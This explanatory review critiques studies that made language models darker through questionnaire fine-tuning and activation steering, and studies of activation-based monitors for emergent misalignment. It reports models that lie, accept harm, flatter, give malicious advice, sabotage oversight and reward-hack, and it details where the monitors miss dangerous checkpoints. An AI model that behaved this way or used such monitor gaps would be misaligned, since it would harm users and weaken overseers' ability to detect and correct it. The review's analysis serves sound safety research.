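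| Measure | No fine-tuning | Machiavellian | Narcissistic | Psychopathic | Combined dark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3 Machiavellianism | 2.73 | 4.22 | 3.81 | 3.96 | 3.99 |
| SD3 narcissism | 2.65 | 3.60 | 3.69 | 3.44 | 3.76 |
| SD3 psychopathy | 2.16 | 3.86 | 3.36 | 3.58 | 3.57 |
| Affective Dissonance (low = more pleasure at suffering) | 4.64 | 2.39 | 3.17 | 2.89 | – |
| Cognitive Empathy | 3.62 | 3.63 | 4.16 | 3.84 | – |
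| Harm accepted, congruent | 22 | 54 | 40 | 50 | 44 |
| Harm accepted, incongruent | 50 | 71 | 68 | 71 | 72 |
| Deceptive lies | 34 | 48 | 54 | 51 | 48 |
| Prosocial honesty | 80 | 74 | 60 | 67 | 77 |

Most measures shifted toward dark triad traits, but two barely changed in some personas. Cognitive Empathy stayed the same in the Machiavellian models and rose only slightly in the psychopathic ones. Prosocial honesty hardly fell in the combined dark models, and across all personas, training explained only 5% of its variance.

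The averages don't show which of the seven models changed. After training, the psychopathic models' Affective Dissonance scores averaged 2.89, with a standard deviation of 1.68, up from 0.36 before training. The largest standard deviation possible with that average is about 2.0, which would require every score to be either 1 or 5. Some of these models probably became almost completely callous while others changed little.

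### How much of the change is circular

The SD3 results are weak evidence that the training had a general effect, because the SD3 covers the same things as the training questionnaires. Lulla and colleagues point out that the SD3 shares no items with them, so the models can't simply have memorised the answers, but some items are close in meaning. One training item is about getting what you want by telling people what they want to hear, and an SD3 item is about saying anything to get what you want. A model that strongly agrees with the first will almost inevitably agree with the second.

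The dilemmas and the deception task are more informative because the models have to make a decision. Lulla and colleagues correctly stress that the training data contained no instructions to deceive or endorse harm, but some of the items come close. The Machiavellian models learned to disagree that "There is no excuse for lying to someone else" and to agree that they would cheat if they were unlikely to get caught. Lying for a dollar is only a small extension of those answers.

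The narcissistic persona is the better test because most of its items are about vanity and self-importance, such as enjoying looking in the mirror or being a special person, and only a few mention manipulating people. The models trained on these items still accepted harm in 40% of the congruent dilemmas, up from 22% before training, and told the most deceptive lies. This resembles the link between modesty items and cheating in people, and it is the study's best evidence that the models learned something broader than the items themselves. Retraining the models without the items about manipulation would make that evidence stronger.

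The increase in lying doesn't look like noise from erratic answers. Lulla and colleagues do acknowledge that the fine-tuned models had become less usable in general and worse at following instructions, because they had overfitted to the short answers in the training data. But random answering would push every percentage in the deception task towards 50. Prosocial honesty started 30 points above 50% and lying 16 points below it, so randomness should have reduced honesty about twice as much as it increased lying. In the combined dark models, lying rose by 14 points and honesty fell by 3.

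### Reasons for accepting harm

The dilemma results are harder to interpret. Conway and Gawronski's method separates two reasons for rejecting harm. Let U be the probability that someone decides by the consequences, and D the probability that, if they don't, they reject the harm because it is wrong. In a congruent dilemma both reasons lead to rejection:

P(reject, congruent) = U + (1 − U) × D

In an incongruent dilemma the consequences favour the harm, so only the rule leads to rejection:

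P(reject, incongruent) = (1 − U) × D

Subtracting the second line from the first gives U. (This D is not the dark factor.) Before training, the models rejected harm in 77.7% of the congruent dilemmas and 50.4% of the incongruent ones, so U was 0.27 and D was 0.504/0.727, or 0.69. In the combined dark models, U was about 0.28 and D was 0.39. On this reading, the training barely changed their concern for consequences but removed nearly half of their aversion to harm.

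U also fell in the Machiavellian models, to 0.17. Lulla and colleagues describe these models as strategically flexible about morality, but a strategist should pay more attention to consequences, and a lower U suggests less. These values are rough because they come from averages over seven models.

A simpler change could also produce the Machiavellian result. If the model said yes to 41% of the dilemmas regardless of their content and answered the rest as it did before training, its acceptance of harm would rise from 22% to 54% in the congruent dilemmas and from 50% to 70% in the incongruent ones. The actual figures were 54% and 71%.

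A habit of saying yes fits the combined dark models less well, since it predicts 64% for the incongruent dilemmas and the actual figure was 72%. The training data balanced "agree" and "disagree", which should have discouraged the habit, and it would not obviously explain why the dark models' Affective Resonance fell. Still, Conway and Gawronski's two-part method can't distinguish this habit from indifference to moral rules. The CNI model, which Wubuli's team used to compare people with prompted models, separately measures a general preference for action or inaction, so running its dilemmas on the fine-tuned models would settle the question.

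### Do the models mirror people?

Lulla and colleagues say that the trained models closely mirrored antisocial people. The models and antisocial people do both have less affective empathy, and narcissistic people, like the narcissistic models, tend to have higher Cognitive Empathy. *Cold hearts and dark minds* lists a study of 263 Serbian students by Gojković and colleagues in which Cognitive Empathy correlated .24 with narcissism, .13 with Machiavellianism and about zero with psychopathy.

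The match is poor in several other places:

- **Empathy.** In people, psychopathy had the strongest link to pleasure at others' suffering. Among the models, the Machiavellian persona changed most on this scale.
- **Dilemmas.** In people, Machiavellianism went with accepting harm in incongruent dilemmas (0.13) and hardly at all in congruent ones (0.01). In the Machiavellian models, acceptance rose by 32 points in the congruent dilemmas and by 22 in the incongruent ones. They became more willing to do harm that achieves nothing.
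- **Psychopathy.** Lulla and colleagues write that psychopathic models, like psychopathic people, differed from others on fewer behavioural tasks. But their psychopathic models accepted harm about as often as the Machiavellian ones did and told slightly more lies.

The claim about lying rests on a small difference. Narcissistic models told 1.62 deceptive lies out of three on average, and Machiavellian models told 1.43. With 35 runs for each persona, that gap is about one standard error, so the order could easily be chance. Even this calculation is generous, because five runs of one model are not five independent cases. The statistical tests in the study treat each run as a separate case. (Their degrees of freedom imply 366 runs, whereas the design described would give 315.)

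Lulla and colleagues also describe their human benchmark inconsistently. When they compare people's empathy with the models', they say that Affective Dissonance was the measure most central to the dark triad in a network analysis of their human data. But in the results they report, Affective Resonance had the strongest links to the other measures (1.21), and Affective Dissonance came third (1.00). Affective Dissonance was, however, the only measure linked to all three traits in the regressions.

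The models may have become darker in general. All three kinds of dark training raised the SD3 psychopathy score more than the other two scores, even when the training was about narcissism. Lulla and colleagues speculate that safety training had suppressed psychopathy in particular and that the suppression was easy to undo. The psychopathy score also started lowest, so it had the most room to rise.

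The Machiavellian training, which used the fewest items, produced higher psychopathy scores than the psychopathy training did, perhaps partly because some items were missing for the GPT models. Prompted models similarly merged the dark traits in moral dilemmas. This overlap would also fit the dark factor that people's dark traits share, so the lack of separation does not in itself distinguish the models from people.

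### What the light models show

The light models are a useful control because they learned from the same items in the same format, but with the opposite answers. Their average SD3 score fell to 1.89, which suggests that training on extreme answers does not by itself make a model darker.

Lulla and colleagues compare the light models' average score with an average of 2.73 before training, but 2.73 is the score for Machiavellianism alone. The mean of the three trait scores is 2.51, so the light models fell by about 0.6 points, roughly half the average rise of 1.2 points in the four dark models. The light models also had less room to move, because 2.51 is closer to the scale's minimum of 1 than to its maximum of 5. They covered 41% of the distance to the minimum, while the dark models covered 49% of the distance to the maximum, a much smaller gap than the one in points.

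A similar limit applies to empathy. Before fine-tuning, the models already scored 4.53 out of 5 on Affective Resonance and 4.64 on Affective Dissonance, so the light models had little room to score higher. Lulla told Crable that very prosocial prompts don't make a model as empathetic as one might expect and leave it "just kind of neutral". Lulla was talking about prompts rather than fine-tuning, but a ceiling on the scores may be part of the reason there too.

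The dilemmas and the deception task left more room for improvement, because the untrained models accepted harm in 22% of the congruent dilemmas and lied in 34% of the decisions where lying was to their advantage. Lulla and colleagues plot the light personas' results on these tasks in a supplement, but the text gives numbers for those personas only on the SD3. If a light model lied much less, that would give developers a reason to try this training as a safety measure and show that training on questionnaire answers can improve conduct as well as worsen it.

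### Still playing a part

Fine-tuning was supposed to make the trait part of the model, but Lulla and colleagues also added a system prompt to stop the models from sticking too closely to the training format. The prompt describes the model as a research tool for simulating personality profiles and includes the instruction "you will emulate behavioral patterns associated with specific traits". This is an instruction to perform a trait, much like the instruction in the Trust Game prompt to act on a persona profile.

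A model that follows this instruction has to work out which profile its training answers describe and then answer as a person with that profile would. The models could do this from as few as 36 items, without a description of the trait in the prompt. The results don't show how they would respond to an ordinary user who hadn't mentioned personality. Rerunning the tests without the system prompt would be an easy way to find out.

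The models also answered only with numbers. A model that chose to lie in the deception task sent no message, and nobody lost money. The overfitting makes it doubtful that these models could carry out a longer task with tools, such as the workplace scenarios of Chen and colleagues. Most of the seven models are proprietary, so the researchers couldn't look for the trait inside them. *Exploitation Without Deception* (2026) has since amplified internal features linked to the dark triad in Llama 3.3 70B.

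### Emergent misalignment

Lulla and colleagues relate their result to emergent misalignment, which is broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow harmful data. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and the model began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. Each dataset had 6,000 requests with either correct or incorrect responses. They gave the fine-tuned models 44 unrelated prompts and counted answers that showed an intent to harm or control people, or that promoted illegal or unethical acts. After training on incorrect car advice, GPT-4o's suggestions for making money quickly included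 robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Training on correct advice or secure code had no such effect.

The OpenAI team argues that a model learns many characters, including malicious ones, from the text it is first trained on. A malicious character is more likely to give bad advice, so fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens that character and brings out the rest of its behaviour. In support of this, the team found internal features for such characters that could be used to increase or suppress the misbehaviour. The effect also appeared when they rewarded reasoning models for wrong answers without showing them examples. Mentions of a "bad boy" persona then appeared in the reasoning of some of these models.

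| | Dark triad fine-tuning | Emergent misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 36 to about 140 | 6,000 per dataset |
| What the model learns to write | Extreme answers about its own personality | Insecure code or bad advice |
| Training describes a character | Yes | No |
| Main tests | Questionnaires and yes-or-no choices | Free answers to ordinary questions |
| Comparison | Opposite answers to the same items | Correct responses to the same requests |

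In emergent misalignment, a model is trained on harmful acts and generalises from them to a character. Fine-tuning on questionnaires does the reverse, training the model on a description of its character and leaving it to generalise to acts. Emergent misalignment is more surprising because nothing in the training data describes the adviser as malicious. A model trained to call itself a cheat is closer to one with a persona prompt, and its later choices are easier to explain as consistency with its self-description.

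The small number of questionnaire items is still striking, but it doesn't mean that any handful of bad examples will corrupt a model. Lulla told Crable that a couple of wrong trivia answers can make ChatGPT toxic. But when the OpenAI team mixed correct and incorrect health advice, misalignment appeared once a quarter of the examples were wrong, or about 1,500 of 6,000.

The question-and-answer format may matter as much as the content. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning on human-written documents with misaligned content did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on synthetic instruction-response pairs based on the same documents did. Lulla and colleagues present their use of questionnaires validated on people as an advantage. But they also turned each item into a question that the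 model answers as itself, which may be why so few items were enough.

Harmful training can also change how a model fills in questionnaires. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), models fine-tuned on harmful data chose extreme ratings more often when they answered in character, and their answers varied more when researchers repeated a question. The dark triad models' SD3 scores also varied more than before, with a standard deviation of 1.27 for psychopathy in the psychopathic persona. A high score from a fine-tuned model may therefore partly reflect a tendency to give extreme and inconsistent answers.

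Dark self-descriptions led to somewhat darker choices in the study by Lulla and colleagues, but a model trained on harmful acts does not always describe itself as harmful. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six narrow datasets and then had the models assess themselves. Some models' self-descriptions matched their harmful output. Others produced harmful output at high rates but described themselves as aligned and rejected their own harmful answers.

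## Steering a model's internal features for dark traits

Fine-tuning on questionnaires made models darker but didn't show what had changed inside them. In *Exploitation Without Deception* (May 2026), Cameron Berg and Roshni Lulla instead amplified a few internal features associated with dark traits in Llama 3.3 70B, without changing its weights, and tested the model's self-descriptions and choices. They report that some features changed how the model described itself but not what it chose, and that none made it lie more.

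### How activation steering works

At each layer of a model, the activations for a word or word fragment are a long list of numbers. Activation steering adds another list of numbers, v, to the activations h at a chosen layer:

h′ = h + c × v

The list v is a direction that researchers associate with a trait, and c sets how strongly they push the model in that direction. A negative c pushes the model away from the trait. The effect stops when the researchers stop adding v.

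A common way to find v is to collect pairs of texts that differ in the trait and subtract the average activations of one side from those of the other. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) steered seven open models this way in *Your LLM, Your Style*. Their main results used two sizes of push, and in Llama 3.1 8B the larger one changed the activations by a little under 30% of their average length. If the push is too strong, the model stops giving usable answers.

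A sparse autoencoder supplies a large set of ready-made directions. It is a separate network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Liu and colleagues trained one with 131,072 entries, of which 64 are active at a time. Each entry is a feature, and many features respond to something recognisable, such as improvisation. A language model usually labels each feature based on what activates it. The label is therefore a guess about what the feature responds to, and amplifying the feature may have some other effect.

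### Two searches for dark features

Berg and Lulla found features to steer by comparing the model's answers to 140 items from dark triad questionnaires under two prompts. One prompt described a deeply Machiavellian person willing to "exploit and deceive without remorse", and the other described a kind and honest person. The model explained its view of each item in two or three sentences. The researchers then steered with the three features whose activation differed most between the dark and the kind answers. These features were labelled "Manipulation and control", "Disregard for societal expectations" and "Acting without consequences".

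Short answers such as "I strongly agree" produced no useful contrast. Yet Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, had changed models' choices by fine-tuning them on only such answers.

When Berg and Lulla repeated the search with 15 scenarios they had written by hand, "Manipulation and control" came first again. The other two features they used for steering were not among the new top five.

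They also searched the feature labels for the words "Machiavellian", "narcissistic" and "threats", and took the three best matches: "Machiavellian concepts", "Narcissistic" and "Threats". None of these was among the features they had found with the contrast method. But the results of a label search depend on the words chosen, and a search for "manipulation" would probably have found "Manipulation and control". The experiment compares only two sets of three features, so it is weak evidence about the two search methods in general.

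The comparison also favours the contrast-found features. Berg and Lulla tried different numbers of features and weights, and settled on three features at a weight of 0.4. They chose these settings using two of the tests that later produced their main results, then applied the same weight to the label-found features.

### Higher questionnaire scores, same choices

As in the fine-tuning study, the model took the Short Dark Triad (SD3), the empathy questionnaire, the moral dilemmas and the sender-receiver deception task. Berg and Lulla added 12 vignettes of their own, which they treat as the measure of behaviour. In one, the model can report a colleague's error for its own advantage. The model answers on a scale from 1 to 5, with higher scores for darker choices. Berg and Lulla acknowledge that nobody has independently validated the vignettes.

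The table shows averages over five runs for each condition. In congruent dilemmas, the harm brings no overall benefit.

| Condition | SD3 | Vignettes | Harm accepted, congruent | Harm accepted, incongruent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 2.56 | 1.38 | 20% | 20% |
| Contrast-found features, weight 0.2 | 2.72 | 1.60 | 18% | 40% |
| Contrast-found features, weight 0.4 | 3.31 | 2.15 | 48% | 50% |
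| Contrast-found features, weight −0.4 | 2.51 | 1.33 | 40% | 36% |
| Label-found features, weight 0.4 | 2.96 | 1.33 | 46% | 56% |
| Machiavellian prompt, no steering | 4.66 | 4.83 | 40% | 50% |

The features chosen by their labels raised the SD3 score by 0.40 but slightly lowered the vignette score. The features found by contrast raised both scores by about three quarters of a point. Berg and Lulla conclude that choosing features by their labels may change a model's self-reports without changing its behaviour.

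A developer who relies on questionnaires might suppress a feature labelled "Narcissistic", see the model's SD3 score fall, and think the model is safer even though its choices haven't changed. Similarly, when Han and colleagues prompted models with agreeable personas, self-reported Agreeableness rose but sycophancy barely changed. In Llama, questionnaire scores and choices diverged even though nothing in the prompt mentioned a trait.

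But steering the features found by label also more than doubled harm acceptance in both kinds of dilemma and raised the callousness score on the empathy questionnaire from 1.77 to 3.00 out of 5. The claim that these features change only self-report is true of the vignettes but not of the dilemmas.

The vignettes also resemble a questionnaire. The standard system prompt for all the tests began "You are taking a personality questionnaire", and the model answered each vignette with a single digit. The gap between the SD3 and vignette results could therefore come from the difference between two kinds of question. Contreras found a similar gap between agree-or-disagree items and scenario items.

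The dilemmas also don't measure dark traits cleanly. Reversing the features found by contrast should have made the model kinder, and its Machiavellianism and psychopathy scores fell slightly. But its narcissism score rose, and it accepted harm in 40% of the congruent dilemmas, twice as often as before. The overall SD3 score and the vignette results both improved slightly, so a tester who checked only those would have missed the change in the dilemmas.

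All three pushes at the higher strength increased harm acceptance in both kinds of dilemma, regardless of the features or direction. Disturbing the activations may be enough to change these answers. Steering with random features would test this, but Berg and Lulla report no such control. Liu and colleagues found that random pushes changed Llama 3.1 8B's choices by an average of only 9 percentage points, compared with 78 for pushes along the intended direction. This makes general disturbance a less likely explanation, though the model and tasks were different.

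On the SD3 and the vignettes, the Machiavellian prompt had a much larger effect than any steering. It described the model as manipulating others for personal gain, so dark answers merely followed the instruction. Steering with the contrast-found features produced about 36% of the prompt's effect on the SD3 and 22% of its effect on the vignettes. Since these features came from answers written under a very similar prompt, steering with them may act like a weaker version of that prompt. The steering results still show that the model can give darker answers when the prompt assigns it no character.

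### What a Cohen's d of 10.62 means

Berg and Lulla report a Cohen's d of 10.62 for the contrast-found features' effect on the vignettes. The average score rose from 1.38 to 2.15, a shift of 0.77. The standard deviation between runs was 0.05 without steering and 0.09 with it, which gives a pooled value of about 0.073:

d = 0.77 / 0.073 ≈ 10.6

The standard deviation here measures only how much one model's average score varied across five runs of the same 12 vignettes, so this d can't be compared with one from a study of people. A lower temperature could shrink that variation and raise d without making the model behave any worse. If people's scores on these vignettes had a standard deviation of 0.6 (an invented figure), the same shift would give a d of 1.3.

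Other values in the same experiment make the problem plainer.

| Comparison on the vignettes | Shift in points | Reported d |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast-found features and no steering | 0.77 | 10.62 |
| Label-found features and no steering | −0.05 | −1.55 |
| Machiavellian prompt and no steering | 3.45 | 106.89 |
| Contrast-found and label-found features | 0.82 | 12.65 |

A shift of −0.05 is about half a point on one of the 12 vignettes, but its d is nearly twice 0.8, the conventional threshold for a large effect. The prompt's shift is 4.5 times that of the features found by contrast, but its d is ten times as large, mostly because the five runs under the prompt had nearly identical averages.

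The large d shows that the shift was not random variation between runs, and a repeat at a lower temperature gave almost the same scores (2.06 on the vignettes and 3.27 on the SD3). The more important question is whether steering would have a similar effect on other vignettes, and the sample for that question is the 12 vignettes.

An average rise of 0.77 across the 12 scores is about 9.2 points in total. Four vignettes account for 7.0 of these points: reporting a colleague's error (2.0), claiming credit for a team's work (2.0), letting a useful misunderstanding persist (1.6) and retaliating for an insult (1.4). The two deception vignettes contributed nothing. Even if the other six shared the remaining 2.2 points equally, the standard deviation of the changes would be about 0.75. The average change is therefore at most about one standard deviation. This is a clear effect, but it is a tenth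 of the reported figure and comes from a single model.

### Does exploitation separate from deception?

The model's answers in the sender-receiver task were the same in every condition, including the Machiavellian prompt. Steering also left the scores on both deception vignettes at 1.00, the lowest possible. One vignette was about letting a colleague take the blame, and the other was about concealing a defect from a car buyer.

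Berg and Lulla suggest that exploitation and deception depend on separate pathways in the model, and that safety training may have protected honesty in particular. If they are right, a model that readily exploits people could pass a safety test that measures only deception.

Six choices between two messages are a coarse test of lying, and Berg and Lulla's checks suggest that this task did not measure willingness to lie. They ran the checks to rule out a habit of choosing the second message, and they succeeded. But when they swapped the payoffs of the two options, the model still recommended option B. A recommendation that misled the receiver before the swap would be honest after it, so the model was apparently not responding to the payoffs. When the researchers let the model explain its choice, its explanations described the outcome as better for itself on items where it would have earned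 the same either way.

The prompt's results support this. An average of 4.83 over 12 vignettes is 58 points out of a possible 60, so the two deception vignettes together must have scored at least 8 out of 10, up from 2 without the prompt (assuming the model gave a usable answer to every vignette). The prompt therefore made the model much more willing to deceive in the vignettes but had no effect in the sender-receiver task. Because that task didn't detect the effect of a Machiavellian prompt, its results are weak evidence about the effect of steering.

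The vignettes are better evidence, because the prompt shows that their scores can change. But the four vignettes that changed most all started at 2.00, and the baseline average implies that the other eight, including the two about deception, started at or near 1. Steering may have mainly amplified choices the model was already slightly willing to make. Testing exploitation and deception vignettes with the same starting scores would help distinguish the two explanations.

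Whether steering affected deception also depends on which acts count as deception. Berg and Lulla classify letting a useful misunderstanding persist as exploitation, although it means profiting from someone's false belief. They classify claiming credit for a team's work as grandiosity, although it misrepresents who did the work. In the dilemmas, steering made the model accept hiding a sexually transmitted disease from a partner. All three acts deceive somebody, so steering did affect some forms of deception.

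None of the three steered features has a label about lying. Berg worked with features associated with deception in earlier research, and amplifying those would be a useful check. If they didn't change the answers in the sender-receiver task either, the problem would probably be the task.

The fine-tuned models also count against the idea that safety training makes deception especially hard to bring out. Lulla and colleagues increased deceptive lies in the same kind of task by fine-tuning on only a few dozen questionnaire answers. Llama 3.3 70B was one of their seven models, but the published averages combine all seven, so it is unclear whether Llama itself lied more. Fine-tuning can also change far more of a model than steering three features does.

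Berg and Lulla have somewhat better evidence that other kinds of antisocial behaviour can occur separately. They amplified one feature at a time, and "Acting without consequences" had the broadest effect. It raised harm acceptance to 36% in congruent dilemmas and 50% in incongruent ones, and made the model more willing to ignore bullying. "Disregard for societal expectations" left harm acceptance in congruent dilemmas at 20%, but made the model more strongly endorse the harms it already accepted.

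They also report that the three features raised the vignette score by 0.19, 0.34 and 0.32 separately, a total of 0.85, but by 0.77 together. This contradicts their claim that the features reinforce one another, with a combined effect larger than the sum of the separate ones. Some vignettes changed much only under the combination, but this could be because steering three features at once is a stronger intervention than steering one.

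### Directions for Honesty-Humility

Berg and Lulla studied only dark traits. In August 2026, Liu and colleagues steered models along 20 behaviour patterns, including the four facets of Honesty-Humility. For each pattern, a language model wrote scenarios with two options, both meant to be sensible. In the fairness scenarios, one option takes an unfair advantage with little risk of getting caught, much like the cheating tasks that psychologists use with people.

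Without steering, the seven models chose the riskier, less controlled or less honest option 21% of the time, averaged over all 20 patterns. Steering raised this to 83% in one direction and lowered it to 10% in the other. Directions taken from first-person choices also worked, though somewhat less strongly, when the model gave advice or carried out a task. These averages include patterns such as tidiness and thrill-seeking, so they don't show how strongly steering affected Honesty-Humility.

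The directions for different facets can be almost unrelated. In Llama 3.1 8B, the directions for fairness and greed avoidance had a cosine of 0.02, where 1 means two directions are the same and 0 means they are at right angles. In people, both facets belong to one factor, and greed avoidance predicts cheating about as well as fairness does. If a model has no such common factor, making it less greedy might not make it fairer.

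However, the scenarios may have produced part of this separation. Liu and colleagues used a language model to write them, and told it to keep greed for luxury or status out of the fairness scenarios and unfair advantage out of the greed scenarios. Two directions at right angles can also affect the same behaviour. When the researchers steered with directions almost unrelated to the pattern they were testing, choices still changed by 43 percentage points on average. Separate features or directions inside a model are therefore not enough to show that the behaviours are separate.

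Liu and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B towards flattery with a direction derived from earlier answers. In one sincerity scenario, a professor who is about to write the model a recommendation letter asks for its opinion of a weak draft paper. The model can flatter the professor or give honest feedback. The steered model said it would give honest feedback, then told the professor "You're a genius" and called the paper brilliant. A test that recorded only the chosen option would have counted this answer as sincere.

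## Whether a personality reading can warn of misbehaviour early

A developer can also use a trait direction without steering the model, by measuring how far the model's activations lie along it. If that reading rose before the model began to misbehave, the developer could stop training or keep the model away from users. Questionnaires and records of an agent's past actions might give a similar warning.

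A useful warning must come before the harm and work for models and tasks that were not used to develop it. It must also improve on testing the behaviour directly. A developer who worries that a model gives dangerous medical advice can ask it medical questions and grade the answers, so a trait reading needs to come earlier, take less work or be harder for the model to game than those tests.

### Taking a reading from activations

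Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed using persona vectors to monitor and predict character changes during fine-tuning. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tried to detect emergent misalignment in four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used seven traits instead of one: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, corrigibility (accepting correction), power-seeking, sycophancy and confidence.

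For each trait, they wrote five system prompts that express it and five that contradict it. For harmlessness, the first five describe the model as safe and responsible, and the other five describe it as having no safety constraints. They combined each prompt with 30 questions and recorded the model's activations at one layer just before it began its answer, which gave 150 sets of activations for each group of five prompts. As in activation steering, the trait's direction d is the difference between the two groups' average activations, here scaled to a length of 1.

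To take a reading, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and averaged the activations h. They then projected the average onto the direction, which means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products:

s = h · d

Suppose a model had only two activations and d was (0.6, 0.8). If fine-tuning changed the average activations from (2, 1) to (1, 3), the score s would rise from 2.0 to 3.0.

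Nghiem and colleagues recorded how much each of the seven scores had changed from its value before fine-tuning. For each model, they trained a random forest (a program that averages the outputs of many decision trees) to estimate the rate of misaligned answers from those seven changes. They measured the actual rate by asking the model 72 open-ended questions and having GPT-4o grade the answers. They classed a checkpoint (a copy of the model at one point in training) as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers, or about five out of 72, were misaligned.

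They built the monitor with four fine-tuning datasets, including insecure code and bad medical advice, and tested it on three others, including risky financial advice. The test covered 468 checkpoints, 217 of them dangerous. For comparison, they also rebuilt the "evil" persona vector of Runjin Chen and colleagues.

| What the monitor used | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
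|---|---|---|
| Seven traits | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| "Evil" persona vector | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Size of the change in activations, in any direction | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Training loss (the model's error on its training data) | 47.0% | 15.9% |

The trait directions carry information about misbehaviour. When the monitor instead used seven directions for unrelated qualities such as humour, formality and warmth, it missed 36.9% of the dangerous checkpoints. In another test, the researchers fine-tuned the models on either dangerous or safe answers to the same questions about extreme sports. Training on the safe answers also changed the models' trait scores considerably (in Llama, by 72% as much as training on the dangerous ones), but the monitor wrongly flagged only 0.9% of the safe checkpoints.

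The monitor's estimates also correlated at .91 with a separate safety score, based on 140 other questions and a different grading model. This is far above any correlation between traits and conduct in people, but people vary much less than these models, many of which the researchers had deliberately corrupted. Each reading was also compared with behaviour at the same checkpoint, so the correlation doesn't show that a reading predicts later behaviour.

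The trait names explain less of this success than they seem to. Honesty, harmlessness and corrigibility together gave the same results as all seven traits. But when Nghiem and colleagues picked the best three traits for each model, the sets for Llama, Mistral and Qwen had no trait in common. The researchers advise against treating the seven scores as separate measures of character. A developer could use the combined reading as an alarm, but a fall in the honesty score wouldn't show that the model was about to lie.

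### Whether the alarm comes first

The model became dangerous during fine-tuning in 24 of the test runs. The seven-trait monitor flagged the danger before the behaviour test did in four of these runs, at the same checkpoint in 16 and later in four, so the median lead time was zero. Nghiem and colleagues therefore describe the monitor as a low-compute way to screen checkpoints, not as a consistent advance warning.

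The monitor gives no advance warning partly because it was trained to estimate a model's current behaviour. The same data could be used to train it to predict behaviour 20 steps later, which would better test whether trait readings change before behaviour does. All five of its false alarms were in runs that later became dangerous, so there may be some early signal.

A lead time of zero may not matter much during fine-tuning. If the model has no access to the outside world, a developer who finds a dangerous checkpoint can go back to an earlier one before anyone is harmed. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tried this, running ordinary behaviour tests every five training steps. In five of the seven cases where misalignment emerged, stopping early avoided it completely while keeping at least 90% of the model's performance on the intended task. On average, the models had completed 93% of their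 learning before misalignment appeared.

The main advantage a trait monitor could have over behaviour tests is therefore that it takes less work. Reading activations for 115 prompts takes less work than generating and grading 72 answers, but calibrating the monitor for one model required behaviour tests on 156 checkpoints, or more than 11,000 answers. That would be worthwhile for a company that fine-tunes the same model many times. The saving could be larger for agents, since a single workplace task can take many steps, but Nghiem and colleagues compared the monitor only with answers to questions.

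At OpenAI, Wang and colleagues found better evidence that an internal signal can reveal a problem that a behaviour test misses. They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after harmful fine-tuning. They ranked the features by how much their activation had increased, then steered the model with the top-ranked features to see which changed its behaviour. The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature, which activates most strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters.

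An increase in this feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones, but the result is less impressive because the researchers had chosen the feature by studying many of the same misaligned models. They also fine-tuned models on mixtures of good and bad data, which gave a more useful result. The feature was already substantially more active when only 5% of the data was bad and the misalignment score was still 0%. Misaligned answers appeared only at much higher proportions of bad data, such as 75% for code.

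This shows that the feature is sensitive to small amounts of bad data, but not that it warns of misbehaviour early. Each mixture produced a separate model, and the models trained on 5% bad data did not go on to misbehave. Judged by the behaviour test alone, flagging them would be a false alarm, though still a useful one if it led the developer to check the data before adding more from the same source.

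Wang and colleagues also describe a model they trained to cheat on coding problems. It scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but its toxic persona feature was more active than before. Other behaviour tests showed that the model had become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, so the feature had signalled a real problem that the main test missed. Such a signal would help most when a developer didn't know which tests to run.

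The researchers acknowledge that their task was relatively easy. They already knew what misbehaviour to look for, a grading model could detect it reliably, and the fine-tuning was short and narrow. Changes during longer, more varied training might be harder to interpret.

Activations can also give a warning while a model is working on a single answer. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) looked for internal signs of reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. These signs often appeared early in the model's reasoning. Such a warning could let people stop an agent before it takes a harmful action, which matters more after deployment, when restoring a checkpoint can't undo the action. However, the monitor detects one kind of misconduct, so it is more like the classifiers for killing or deception in text games than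 a reading of personality.

### New models and new kinds of training

The seven-trait monitor did not transfer reliably to larger models. Nghiem and colleagues applied it without recalibration to two 14-billion-parameter models. On Phi-4 it caught every dangerous checkpoint and wrongly flagged 7.4% of the safe ones, but on Qwen 2.5 it missed all 55 dangerous checkpoints. A simpler linear version missed 19, and recalibrating the original monitor on Qwen's own data reduced its misses to nine.

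The original monitor was calibrated on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. It missed about 22% of the dangerous checkpoints when the researchers updated all of a model's weights instead. It also failed on models that were already misaligned when fine-tuning began, presumably because it measures change from the starting point.

The choice of calibration data matters just as much. When Nghiem and colleagues calibrated the monitor on three of the original four datasets and tested it on the fourth, bad medical advice, it missed 85% of the dangerous checkpoints in Llama and all of them in Qwen and Gemma. A later analysis may help explain these misses. Without any examples of harmful advice, the monitor missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints when its calibration data included reckless answers about extreme sports, and 68% when it didn't.

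In that last case, Qwen and Gemma had no dangerous checkpoints in their calibration data. A random forest averages the values it was trained on, so if they are all below 6%, it can't predict a higher one. The misses therefore don't prove that the trait readings failed, but they show that a developer must produce some misaligned versions of a model and measure their behaviour before this kind of monitor can detect another.

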